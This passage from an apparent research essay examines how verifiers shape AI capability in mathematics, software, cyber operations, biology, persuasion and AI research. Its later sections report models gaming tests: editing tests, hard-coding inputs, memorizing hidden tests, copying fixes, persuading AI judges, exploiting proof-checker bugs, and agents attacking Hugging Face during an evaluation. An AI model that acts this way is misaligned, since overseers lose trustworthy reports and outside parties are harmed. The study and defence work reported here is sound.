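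Outside software can therefore supply the robot's knowledge of geometry and order, but only part of its knowledge of touch. The missing knowledge matters less for moving erasers, where the robot can try again. Premise 3 still mostly holds for tasks where a single slip can't be undone, such as carrying glasses or pouring hot oil.

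## Which fields have cheap, reliable verifiers, and do the dangerous ones?

What a hybrid system can do in a field depends heavily on four properties of the verifier, including whether its feedback arrives in time to prevent harm. A proof checker can check a proof before anyone relies on it, but a robot that drops an egg gets reliable feedback too late to save the egg.

- *Cost per check* is the money, computing time or human effort that one verdict takes.
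- *Soundness* is rarely perfect outside mathematics, so what matters in practice is how often the verifier accepts a wrong candidate.
- *Coverage* is how much of the real goal the verifier tests. The haulage firm's route checker covers weight limits and driving hours, but not whether the customers will order again.
- *Delay* is the time between proposing a candidate and getting the verdict.

Cost and delay limit a system in different ways. With more money, a firm can run a thousand tests at once, but it can't shorten a test that takes three days. A model that learns from each failure must wait for one result before its next attempt. In eight weeks, it could make about 4.8 million attempts with a one-second check, but only 18 with a three-day check.

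### Wei's claim

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. He calls this verifier's law, and he also makes the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for most people. An answer key or a good set of tests, prepared in advance, can make later checks quick.

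According to Wei, a task suits training when it meets five conditions:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The verifier can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Conditions 2 and 3 correspond to delay and cost, and condition 4 combines soundness with coverage. Condition 5 is the smooth score that helped AlphaEvolve. Wei argues that the law holds because training consists of many small adjustments to a neural network, and a fast, accurate verifier allows more adjustments and makes each one more informative.

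His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, nearly all well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, and their results can't show that AI does worse on tasks that are hard to verify.

The word "proportional" is also too strong. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether two 300-digit primes multiply to a given product, but nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from the product on today's computers. Planning is closer to what Wei would have predicted. Even with a perfect checker, o1-preview failed to plan trips through ten cities, but Gemini 3 Flash later planned them without one.

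Alperen Keles, whose essay on the subject Wei recommends, objects instead that a machine checks only the facts a person has chosen to check. Two people would probably not write the same tests for the same system, so coverage depends on human judgement, even when the check is fast and sound.

In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check from problems that merely resemble checkable ones. A model can train on competition mathematics with an answer key and then work on problems that have none. Kim adds that an agent can build its own checks for parts of a problem while working on it. Both points make it risky to infer that AI will stay weak in a field because the field has no verifier. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute thinks models are getting better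 at attacking computers largely as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

### Checking before acting and trying things out

A system can check an action before taking it by consulting a formal model or a simulator. Mistakes then waste only computing time, but the model may be wrong. The system can instead act and observe the result. This feedback is free of modelling errors, but a mistake can be expensive or irreversible, or other people may notice it and prevent further attempts.

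How much someone loses by making a mistake also depends on who they are. A haulage firm that breaks a bridge has to pay for it, but a criminal who crashes a hospital's computers while trying to break in does not pay for the damage. The criminal can therefore test an attack by trying it and lose little if it fails, even though it does great harm to everyone else.

The table gives rough judgements for eight fields, and the easiest tasks in a field can differ a lot from the hardest. In the row on AI research, "loss" is the error score that training reduces.

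| Field | Cost per check | Soundness | Coverage of the real goal | Delay | Cost of a failed attempt to the person trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Low | Very high | High if the formal statement is right | Seconds to minutes | Almost none |
| Software | Low | Fair, since tests miss rare errors | High for ports, lower for new products | Seconds to hours | Low in testing, higher once people use the program |
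| Cyber operations | Low | High for gaining access | Low for staying unnoticed | Minutes to hours | Low unless somebody notices |
| AI research | Low for small experiments, high for large ones | High for speed and loss | Low for the worth of an idea | Minutes to months | Wasted computing time |
| Biology | High | Fairly high for a finished experiment | Partial | Days to weeks | Weeks of work and materials |
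| Persuasion | Low | Low | Low for lasting effects | Minutes to months | Usually low |
| Robotics | Low in simulation | High for geometry, lower for contact | Partial | Seconds | Anything from a retry to a broken object |
| Long-range strategy | Very high | No sound verifier | Low | Years | Often irreversible |

The rows on mathematics, software and robotics summarize the two previous sections. The other fields matter more for the question of danger.

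### Cyber operations

An attacker who tries to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether it worked, so the target serves as a verifier. AISI measures how far language models get without human help in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

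A month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, two equally good versions could differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

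AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%.

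These runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

For these tests, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. It also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login credentials. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) notes that the network had no active defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.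 He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Without defenders, a range can test whether an attacker gets in but hardly whether anyone would have noticed. That part of the goal also seems to be improving more slowly. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

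| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Attackers can tell immediately whether a break-in worked, but they get no message when a security team starts watching. This may explain why the evasion score hardly moved, although one comparison of two models can't establish it. The table also shows that scores on separate skills are a poor guide to performance on long tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network attacks but never completed Zero Energy.

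Real attackers so far have mostly used AI for simpler work. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which breached systems or put services out of action. The attackers use agent software designed to test an organization's own defences, and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The weaknesses they exploit are not new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions guessable passwords and systems left exposed to the internet, and quotes the centre's warning that tools can now find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years.

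The NCSC's annual report covers the twelve months before that rise. It counts 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, but these totals include attacks of every kind. It also describes AI as making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute" (quoted in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects attackers' goals to stay much the same while their speed and scale increase.

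Open-weight models matter here because no company can monitor or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In 2025 they trailed the best commercial models on AISI's cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the smaller gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the commercial models' more recent jumps.

### Biology

Biology has real feedback too, but it comes slowly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of the time, without safety filters.

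Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core of the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

The intermediate steps gave more information. The group with language models was ahead on 21 of 22 of them, and it succeeded at the cell culture task about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, a language model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, although the estimate is also compatible with no benefit.

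Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they had only 39 four-hour sessions, and some procedures took several days. On one task, the models often gave wrong technical answers, which a novice would have struggled to detect before the experiment failed. Manual skill was probably another obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model.

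Language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much current models could help. A better model might save a novice some failed attempts, but it can't make cells grow faster. The trial also didn't include experienced scientists, who need less help with the manual work and can recognize a bad result earlier.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no sound verifier. A researcher can ask people how much they agree with a policy before and after a conversation, but their answers show only what they are willing to say at that moment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion this way in three of its four experiments, which had 6,923 participants in all. In text chats, either a language model or a person argued for a position on a British policy issue.

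The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and 19 professional canvassers. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the language models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. No individual persuader did better than the models' average.

The models had no verifier to consult during a chat. They followed instructions to provide a lot of information, a strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective.

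Feedback on individual chats did little for the human experts. Before a second round, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each earlier chat had moved the other person and what the language model would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the models closed only when the models had to write as briefly and as slowly as humans do.

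The persuaders who made more factual claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Optimizing persuasion by measuring people's reactions would therefore do little or nothing to discourage false claims.

The measured effects also shrink with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The measurement straight after the chat overstated the models' lasting effect almost sevenfold. A shift of 1.9 points might still matter in a close election, but a campaign would have to get many voters to chat for about 14 minutes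 each.

Persuasion can achieve some goals without a lasting effect. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later, but people had already given the money. A fraudster likewise has to persuade the victim only once, and can reliably tell whether the attempt worked by whether the money arrives.

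### AI research

Some parts of AI research are easy to verify because a program can measure how long a model takes to train and what loss it reaches. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects in which agents beat human experts on such tasks, including training a small language model faster and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. It also cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks of work on training a smaller model.

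Measuring whether an idea is worth pursuing is much harder. Peer review, the usual verifier, is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference on machine learning had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many machine-written papers and report only the accepted ones. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

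In what they call shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra money for computing. The original researchers graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

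The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Human graders later raised many of the same objections. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and each had given up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. This resembles the obfuscated stacking puzzles, where the checker's objections were correct but the model could not propose anything better.

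Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness produced nearly all the same faults. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both models also have stronger successors.

Agents that only do the engineering can still speed up AI development. If engineering takes half of a project's time, doing it instantly would at most double the pace, and if it takes 80%, the limit is a factor of five. The lack of a verifier for ideas therefore limits the speedup but still allows a large one.

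### Does danger require a sound verifier?

Cyber operations are a dangerous field with a sound verifier, since a break-in is easy to confirm. In persuasion, language models outdid experts without any sound verifier. Both cases weaken a possible argument that hybrid systems, despite their successes in mathematics and software, pose little danger because dangerous fields lack sound verifiers.

The argument also assumes that an attacker needs to succeed reliably. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure ends the whole effort with probability *q*, because someone catches the attacker, closes the weakness or cuts off the money. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding eventually is

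$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Eventual success if 5% of attempts work | Eventual success if 0.1% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 9% |
| 10% | 34% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.1% |

An attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence will eventually succeed even with a poor proposer, as long as they can recognize success, which is often directly observable. A good verifier becomes valuable when each failure is likely to end the effort, because the attacker has to be right almost the first time and the verifier catches mistakes before the attacker acts on them. Defenders can therefore reduce the danger without making the model worse, by noticing failed attempts and responding to them.

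Attempts on one target are rarely independent. As in the planning experiments, a system that has failed on a problem many times may never solve it. This protects a well-defended firm, but not firms in general. Suppose that 2% of firms have a weakness that an agent can exploit. A thousand attempts on a firm without the weakness would all fail, while one attempt on each of a thousand firms would get into about 20. At $168 per attempt, that would cost about $8,400 per break-in. An attacker who doesn't care which firm they break into can therefore work with a success rate that would be useless against a particular firm. The attacks that the NCSC describes follow this pattern.

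The lack of a sound verifier thus offers little protection against mass attacks on weakly defended computers, fraud, or large-scale persuasion. It also doesn't rule out unintended harm, such as the unauthorized actions of agents under test (see the next section). It offers more protection where the attacker has few attempts, such as when breaking into a network that a capable security team is watching. The flat scores on evasion suggest that models have not yet overcome this difficulty.

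Laboratory work with dangerous organisms also allows few attempts because each takes so long. But a low success rate is less reassuring there than in most fields, since one success could do enormous harm. Nine of the 153 novices in the trial completed the core of the workflow, five of them without a language model.

Long-range strategy fits the skeptics' argument best. A plan to gain lasting power over a country or an industry takes years, meets opponents who adapt, and can't start over after a serious mistake. An agent could still check parts of such a plan, as Kim suggests, by confirming that it has access to an account or that a payment has arrived. No available check can confirm that the parts will together achieve the goal. Human strategists also lack such a check, and some still succeed. An agent would be in roughly the same position, and its success would depend on its own judgement.

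## What happens when the proposer exploits flaws in its verifier?

Soundness, one of the four properties used above to compare fields, depends on how often a verifier approves a wrong candidate, an error called a *false acceptance*. Even if a verifier seldom makes this error, most of the answers it approves can be wrong, without any attempt to fool it.

### Wrong answers from selection alone

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is right, and that the verifier accepts all of these and a share *e* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then

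$$\frac{p}{p+e(1-p)}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of wrong ones. If 10% of 10,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 1,000 correct ones and 90 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted candidates are correct. If only 0.1% are correct, it accepts 10 correct ones and about 100 wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted candidates are correct. The table shows this percentage for three verifiers.

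| Candidates that are right | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong ones | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore be useless on hard ones. If it also rejects some correct candidates, the share of accepted candidates that are correct falls further. In the first example, rejecting half of the correct candidates would lower that share from 92% to 85%.

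Extra attempts do similar damage. Suppose a generate-and-test loop works on 100 problems and stops on each one at the first accepted answer. Each attempt has a 10% chance of being right on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The verifier again accepts 1% of wrong answers.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted answer | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
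| 10 | 39 | 31 | 80% |
| 100 | 82 | 46 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 46% |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 18 answers, all of them wrong. Extra attempts on a problem the model can't solve only waste money if the verifier is sound, but an unsound verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer.

Both calculations treat *e* as fixed, but it depends on where the wrong candidates come from. A test suite that catches 99% of a programmer's ordinary mistakes may catch none of the incorrect programs written specifically to pass it. A search drifts towards such programs even if nobody intends it to, because it keeps and builds on whatever scores well.

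### Flaws in physics simulators

Evolutionary programs, which have no intentions, found flaws in simulators long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples. Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, using a simulator that calculated movement with a simple method that worked well for typical motion. Some creatures evolved movements that exploited its errors. After Sims patched the flaws, the creatures evolved other movements that obeyed the laws of physics. In another experiment, creatures shrank to a few cells because a small body made the simulator use larger, less accurate time steps.

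An aircraft-landing program from 1998 similarly got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero.

Modern robot planners search simulators far more intensively. The controller in *Objectives as Policies*, described earlier, simulates 1,000 movements for every 0.08 seconds of motion. If one simulated movement in 100,000 succeeded only because of a flaw, the controller would find one about every eight seconds. However, Lu and colleagues traced most of their real-world failures to wrong friction estimates, so exploited flaws were probably not the main problem there.

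### Tests that no honest program can pass

When the proposer is a language model, it can also read the tests, understand how they work and look for a way around them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models exploit flawed tests. They took two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects), and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one problem, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. Other tasks had two tests that contradicted each other. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass meant the model had violated its instructions.

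| Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs, one altered test | GPT-5 | 76% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Real bugs, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | o3 | 49% |
| Short problems, one altered test | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | o3 | 33% |
| | GPT-5 | 1% |

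Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating. Models edited the tests, wrote special handling for the tested input, made comparisons return true whatever the values, or kept a hidden record so that the same input gave different results. When given contradictory tests for real bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

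More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. These rates come from 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary, solvable tasks.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 solvable tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent could run one set of tests that checked each feature separately, but it never saw a second set that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The task description required these combinations, and a reference program passed both sets.

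Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points for Anthropic's agent Claude Code. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. On the largest tasks, the worst gap was 100 points. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings they widened it.

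Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. But *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove an exploit, since the program may be unfinished. One agent in *SpecBench* clearly did exploit the tests, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized their inputs. Unfinished programs may explain much of the rest of the gap, which would fit the finding that weaker models had larger gaps. Either way, someone who relies on the visible tests has accepted a program that doesn't work.

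### One model with three scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses coding tests to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In some cases, the model got information about hidden tests or found code that gave the expected answer.

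| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

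Exploits can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given accidentally impossible tasks, similar to those that *ImpossibleBench* makes impossible on purpose.

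### Tests that reject correct work and tests that accept wrong work

OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and found tests that rejected correct solutions and tests that accepted incorrect ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they examined. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct work because they demanded implementation details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they rejected it because they checked for features that the description left out.

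OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict. It would seldom have included problems whose tests accept wrong work, because those problems are easier to pass.

Tests that are too strict can also reward recall of training data instead of problem-solving. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which helped it guess an unstated requirement. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks, which means that material was in their training data.

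OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. *OpenAI's Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. False acceptance was therefore the less common fault, and the two reviews differed most on it.

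Some models passed tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro by looking up existing solutions. *The Decoder's OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, cites figures from the coding company Cursor showing that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model could solve most of the tasks it had been looking up without retrieving the fix.

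Blocking access to the answer doesn't stop models from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two findings are compatible because a model that can solve a problem has no need to look for the answer, while an impossible test is easier to get around in simple code. Gui attributes the searching to habits learned in training environments that leaked answers, which the next section discusses.

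### Language models as judges

A second language model can read a solution and check it for cheating. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in the records of runs that had passed impossible tasks. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the real bugs, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 57% to 65%.

In one case they missed, the task was to replace outdated setting names in a program. The altered test required the program to prefer the old name, and the agent justified this as "backward compatibility". The judge accepted the explanation, although it contradicted the purpose of the task. Unlike a proof checker, a judge that reads the agent's reasoning can be persuaded by an explanation.

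*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants flaws in 89 coding environments so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one, without needing a judge. This gives a clear answer for the planted flaws but cannot detect exploits of other flaws.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. *Machine Logic's Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The software around the kernel, which reports whether a proof has passed, can also have bugs.

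*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a flaw in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this flaw. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later checked what the proofs from three provers relied on, and found that only the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had successful proofs that depended on the flaw, and only on PutnamBench.

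Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports another flaw outside the kernel, in how Lean handled pieces of text. The flaw made a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to have passed.

Lean's kernel had several bugs in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds 1, one always reaches 1. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel, and it also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation that nanoda had the check that the kernel lacked, but a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated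 bug, which the "disproof" also exploited. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

The table lists the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed between July and September, and how the bugs affected other ways of checking a proof. Comparator is a strict tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and lean4lean is another independent checker.

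| Fixed | Who found it | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator was affected, and so was lean4lean; nanoda did not have this bug |
| 14 September, stored comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 14 September, a check that gave the wrong answer | Selsam, as above | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not |
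| 14 September, memory management | Selsam, as above | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own software were not affected |

According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, only a deliberately constructed input can exploit the three September bugs, so ordinary mistakes in a proof would not trigger them. The kernel's false-acceptance rate is therefore still close to zero for a mathematician who checks her own proofs. That rate may not hold for a system that generates thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes. Lean's developers advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to keep both checkers up to date.

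### How well the defences work

*ImpossibleBench* provides some of the few measurements of how much a defence reduces cheating.

| Defence | Tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to stop at a faulty test | Short problems, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same | Real bugs, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Letting the model report a faulty task and quit | Real bugs, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
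| The same | Real bugs, o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Allowing one submission instead of several | Real bugs, average of all models | 38% | 33% |
| Hiding the tests | Real bugs | up to 76% | close to zero |

The option to quit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the models lost useful feedback. Read-only access to the tests restored their scores and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from using the other three methods. Hidden tests also have to stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol found out about some of METR's. If a developer keeps sending the results of hidden tests back to the agent, the tests gradually become visible ones.

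A second verifier helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose 0.1% of candidates are right and each verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 0.01% of the wrong candidates, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 9% to 91%. If the second verifier repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, the share rises only to 25%. Separately written programs can still share mistakes. nanoda accepted the false proof from one of the September bugs, and lean4lean had the July bug because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

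*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists two further ways to protect a checker: proving the kernel correct or keeping it small enough for people to check. A small kernel leaves less room for bugs, but the flaws behind the DeepSeek proofs and the false Fermat proof were outside the kernel. The audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* caught the DeepSeek proofs by having Lean list the assumptions behind each theorem, instead of trusting a message that the proof had compiled. None of these checks detects a theorem that someone formalized incorrectly.

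Human audits find problems that programs miss, but they are expensive and incomplete. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. The later audit, which assigned at least six engineers to each problem it examined, still found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500. When people audit a model's behaviour, the model may also learn to hide what they look for. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough to be caught, and said it could become more concerned if future models seemed to cheat much less.

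## Does training on a verifier's verdicts move its knowledge into the model?

In the hybrid systems described so far, a verifier checks candidates while the system solves a problem. Developers also use verifiers earlier, to train the language model. In *training on verifiable rewards*, the verifier is a program that scores each of the model's answers, and the score serves as the reward. The trained model can then work without the verifier. If this training moved the verifier's knowledge into the model, nobody would need to attach the verifier afterwards.

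### How the training works

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it tries. A typical version works like this:

1. The trainer picks a question whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several answers, for example 16.
3. The program gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
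4. The trainer compares each reward with the average for the group.
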